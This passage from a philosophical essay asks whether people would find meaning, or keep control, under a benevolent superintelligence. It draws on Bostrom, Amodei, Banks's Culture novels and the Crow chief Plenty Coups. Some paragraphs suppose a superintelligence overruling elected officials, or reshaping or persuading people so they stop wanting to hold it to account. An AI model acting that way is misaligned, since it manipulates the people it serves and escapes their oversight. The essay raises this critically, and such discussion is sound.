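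Bostrom said in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024) that practical necessities hold a life together as an exoskeleton holds an insect. People get up because they have to earn the rent. Without such needs, they might turn into contented "pleasure blobs". The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence" against futility, including great pleasure, richer experiences of beauty and truth, and purposes that people invent for themselves.

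Golf is his example of a made-up purpose. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but her goal is to get it there herself with a club, so no machine can achieve that goal for her. People could set themselves goals like this however capable AI became.

In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that hobbies can't give meaning to a life because they are optional: if you stopped, nothing would change. This is why he regards Contact as the only source of meaning for many of the Culture's citizens. But Heath treats being optional and making no difference as the same thing. A lifeboat volunteer can resign whenever she likes, yet her work matters because people may drown without her. If a hobby seems trivial, that is probably because so little depends on it, not because it is optional.

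Bostrom's best answer is that some things depend on a particular person even when a machine could do the task. If Ann cares about Ben and he wants her to do something herself, she can't satisfy him by sending a robot. Many traditions also require people to take part, so a family that sent machines to its religious festival wouldn't be keeping the festival going. At a wedding, the couple want the speech that their friend wrote. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors, once urgent problems no longer take up their attention.

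Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of these purposes gimmicky. One person could promise to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, which would give the friend a real reason to climb it. The example seems silly because the first person created the need so that the friend could fill it. If a grandmother misses her grandson and asks him to dinner, he has a good reason to go. If she asks him to weed a garden that a machine weeds every night, because she has read that young men need a purpose, he will feel foolish when he finds out. So Yudkowsky is right about invented roles, but many of the roles people have in one another's lives exist because somebody already wanted that particular person.

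Whether such roles are enough depends partly on what meaning is. In Hammerton's summary of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom accepts that, by this standard, something would be missing if human effort produced nothing that AI couldn't. But he asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people would have more time to do in utopia. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this view against its rivals nor explains how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning.

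Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he thinks the problem of meaning is easier than the economic one. He says it is very likely a mistake to think a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't bother them much. He enjoys cycling up mountains although other people are far faster, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. He admits he has no clear answers.

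Amodei is right that people can be happy without being the best at what they do. The world's best dentist doesn't make other dentists unhappy. But she can treat only a few patients a day, so people still need the others. An AI dentist could treat everybody, and human dentists would then not be needed, which is very different from being second best. Amodei replies that people love many activities with no economic value. That is true, but most people fit these activities around work and family duties, so their enjoyment of a weekend of cycling is weak evidence that they would enjoy a life with no other commitments.

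Near the end of the essay, Amodei praises *The Player of Games*. Gurgeh beats the emperor at his own game, and Amodei takes this as a sign that the Culture's values, which include fairness and autonomy, are a winning strategy. He doesn't mention that Gurgeh was blackmailed into playing.

### A parent, an amateur musician and a statesman

The mother of a four-year-old is an easy case for Amodei's claim, because she has never needed to be the best mother in the world. Her daughter looks for her in the audience at the school concert and would not accept a better-informed stranger. Bostrom's answer also applies, since the child wants this particular person. However, Quartz's *Will we lose our rights as parents* points out that an AI carer would have endless energy and patience, and asks what would happen if the child preferred it. Children become attached to whoever looks after them, so if the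 AI got up every night, answered every question and never lost its temper, the girl might start looking for it at the concert instead. To remain the person her daughter looks for, the mother has to keep doing much of the care herself, including some that the AI would do better.

The loss is smaller for an amateur musician. Banks told Roberts that art in the Culture is important, but only at an amateur level. People make it because they enjoy it, not to prove their brilliance, since they know that almost any Mind could do better. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony as good as his. It says it could, and compares him to a climber who struggles up a mountain and meets people at the top who flew there for a picnic. An amateur string quartet also needs its viola player in a modest way, since the other three can't play quartets without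 her. A machine could play her part, but they would no longer be four friends playing together. This is good news for amateurs and the much larger number of people who might become amateurs, but it doesn't help a composer who wanted to write music that the world couldn't get from anyone else.

A statesman has more to lose than either of them. Amodei's point about rank applies to him too, since he doesn't have to be the cleverest person in the country, and elected leaders hardly ever are. But his decisions have to take effect. Unlike a cyclist, who has still climbed the mountain if he comes last, a minister has not governed if an AI overrules him. A made-up purpose can't replace this, because he wants to change what happens to other people. Banks sends the Culture's megalomaniacs into elaborate games, some of which take up entire artificial worlds. Such a game may satisfy somebody who only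 wanted to feel like an emperor, but somebody who wanted to end a famine would find it insulting, unless the Minds had already ended the famine.

Even in utopia, people would still disagree about how to live, and Astral Codex Ten argues that Bostrom pays too little attention to politics as a source of meaning. Bostrom briefly mentions places where people could live without utopia's protection, so that climbing a mountain could again kill them. Suppose a climber there makes the machines promise not to rescue her, then falls into a crevasse and begs for help. Should they save her? An AI could predict exactly what each policy would lead to, but people would still have to decide what sort of place they wanted. A superintelligence could leave such questions to them and accept their answers. A politician who enjoyed persuading people might then live well. One who wanted to command them would not,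 but nobody is obliged to give him that power.

The statesman's case also shows that being needed is only part of the problem. The parent and the musician mostly want particular people to want them, and a benevolent superintelligence could leave that alone. But a citizen who wants a say in public decisions won't get it from better hobbies or closer friendships. She needs the superintelligence to give up some power, or at least to let people hold it to account.

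### What the discomfort is evidence of

Somebody who feels uneasy about the Culture may be sensing that the machines wrongly dominate people, or may simply hate ranking below them. If the unease is a response to domination, it should fade when people get an effective veto over the machines, and return when they lose it. If it comes from rivalry, it should fade when the machines keep out of sight, even if they still control everything.

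Evidence from people today supports both explanations a little. In Złotowski's experiment, participants felt less threatened by robots that had to obey, which suggests that control matters to them. But Langer and Rodin's nursing-home residents seemed content with a few small choices, although they had no real power, and Lee Sedol was miserable although no machine had any power over him. Whether people feel a loss therefore doesn't reliably show whether they have a master. Similarly, whether people liked living under a benevolent superintelligence wouldn't prove whether it had wronged them.

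People can also want to be needed without wanting to beat anyone. Suppose a doctor learns that an AI has cured all her patients. If she is a little sad as well as delighted, she must have wanted to cure them herself. That wish is about herself, but it needn't be rivalry, since she might feel just as sad if the disease had died out by itself. On Metz's view, she has lost something valuable because she no longer does the good she used to do. On Bostrom's, she may still have a great deal, because she can be glad that her patients are well.

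The wish to be needed may once have kept people safe. A person whom nobody needed may have been the first to go hungry in a bad winter, so people who worried about being useless had an advantage. If so, the worry would be unnecessary in the Culture, where the Minds look after everybody anyway, but well founded in a country whose rulers no longer needed workers, soldiers or taxpayers. Until people know which of these they are heading for, they would be unwise to get rid of the worry just because it is unpleasant.

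### Changing the feeling instead of the situation

A superintelligence might be able to remove people's wish to be needed. Bostrom expects human nature to become fully malleable, so that people could edit out that wish. Banks told Roberts that people would probably have to change their genes before they could build any kind of utopia, although he was thinking of selfishness and hostility to strangers.

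Philosophers call a desire adaptive when people have fitted it to what they can get. Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen worried about more serious cases, such as very poor people and oppressed wives who learn to expect little and be grateful for small mercies. If a government asked only whether they were satisfied, it might conclude that nothing was wrong. By the same reasoning, citizens' satisfaction wouldn't show that AI rule was acceptable if the AI had taught or altered them to be satisfied.

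But people's desires can change without anyone manipulating them. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has adapted, and nobody thinks she should have stayed miserable. Elster himself distinguished between desires that shift without people noticing and desires that they change on purpose. The runner also differs from an oppressed wife, who has a better option that somebody is keeping from her. Nora would still be in Torvald's power if she took a pill that made her enjoy it, and she would be less likely to leave.

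It matters which loss people are trying to get over. Someone who grieves because a machine plays better chess could change that feeling without hiding a problem, because once the grief is gone, nothing is left to put right. But people who stop minding that they can't hold an AI to account still can't do so, and they have lost their main reason to check whether it is treating them well. A mistake that people with unaltered feelings would have noticed and protested about might then go on for centuries.

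It would help if society allowed such changes only for people who had asked for them, could undo them, and had spent time living with the alternative. Some could also remain unaltered, so that society could check whether the arrangement was acceptable to people who hadn't been changed to accept it. These safeguards could still fail, because a superintelligence that is good at persuasion might get people to ask for the change.

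People's current feelings aren't a neutral standard, however. Heath observes that cultures tend to value what their institutions need, so a society under constant threat admires warriors and one with factories prizes punctuality. A society that needs workers has good reason to teach its children that idleness is shameful. The wish to be useful may therefore be partly an adaptation too, in this case to scarcity. If so, a generation that grew up without scarcity might lack that wish without having a false picture of life. But it would also be fair to ask who shaped that generation's feelings and whether those people gained from it.

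### After the buffalo

Amodei says that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting was meaningless, and that modern society was well fed but had no purpose. He means this as a reason for hope, since people today find plenty of purpose. But some hunting peoples did lose their way of life, and one of their leaders described what it was like.

Plenty Coups was a chief of the Crow, a people of the northern American plains whose lives centred on hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. According to *A Different Kind of Courage* (Taylor, 2007), the Crow gave up hunting and moved to a reservation, more or less under pressure, near the end of the nineteenth century. Many of them survived, but their culture did not. In the late 1920s, Plenty Coups recalled that the end of the buffalo had left his people in a despair they never recovered from, and that "after this nothing happened."

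The philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what it would mean for that to be literally true. On his reading in *Radical Hope* (2006), the Crow had lost the framework that made their actions count as anything. A warrior won honour by counting coup, for instance by striking an armed enemy with a special stick. Once the tribes no longer fought, a man could still wave the stick, but however brave he was, he would not be counting coup. Even cooking a meal was different when it no longer prepared anybody for a hunt or a battle. Vishal's *When the buffalo went away* quotes Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, on raising her grandchildren on the reservation: "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

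This is a deeper loss than being outperformed. A chess player who loses to a computer still knows what a good move is, but a young Crow man who wanted to be brave no longer knew what bravery was. If AI took over work, science and government, people who had built their lives around being a good provider or a good discoverer might face a similar loss. They would still have the ability and the will, but no situation in which to use them.

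Lear thinks Plenty Coups responded admirably. As a boy, Plenty Coups dreamed that a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except one, where a chickadee lived. The Crow admired the chickadee, a small bird, for listening and learning from others. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would overwhelm the plains, and that the Crow should survive by learning. Plenty Coups later urged young people to get an education, and he negotiated to keep some of the tribe's land. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, a commitment to the idea that something good would come, although he didn't yet have the concepts to say what it would be. People who expect a superintelligence may be in the same position. Bostrom's quiet values are at best a guess about what a good life would consist of.

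The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear wavers between saying that the Crow way of life became impossible and saying that it became unintelligible. People who are merely prevented from hunting still know what they are missing and could take it up again, but if hunting no longer makes sense to them, giving them back the buffalo wouldn't be enough. Plenty Coups also did a good deal in the period when, by his account, "nothing happened". He farmed, travelled to Washington to argue for his people, and in 1921 laid his war bonnet and coup stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. He may have been expressing grief rather than describing the end of meaning.

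The comparison with AI is also limited because the Crow lost more than meaning. Settlers and the United States government took most of their land, and disease and hunger killed many of them. Officials tried to suppress their religion and sent their children to boarding schools. Any people would lose heart under such treatment, so we can't learn from the Crow's experience how people would feel if they lost their central role but stayed rich, safe and free to keep their customs. A benevolent superintelligence would presumably protect those customs, or at least leave them alone.

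In another way, the Crow had an advantage that people in Bostrom's utopia would lack. The way of life forced on them was foreign, but Crow men and women could still become farmers, nurses, soldiers and lawyers, doing work that other people needed. Their descendants recovered a good deal, and today the tribe has its own government and college. People in a post-instrumental world would have to find new roles without any practical need to guide them.

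Plenty Coups also had to hope because he couldn't stop the railways or bring back the buffalo. People facing superintelligence still have a choice. If they act as if human control has already ended, they may adapt with great courage to a future they could have refused.
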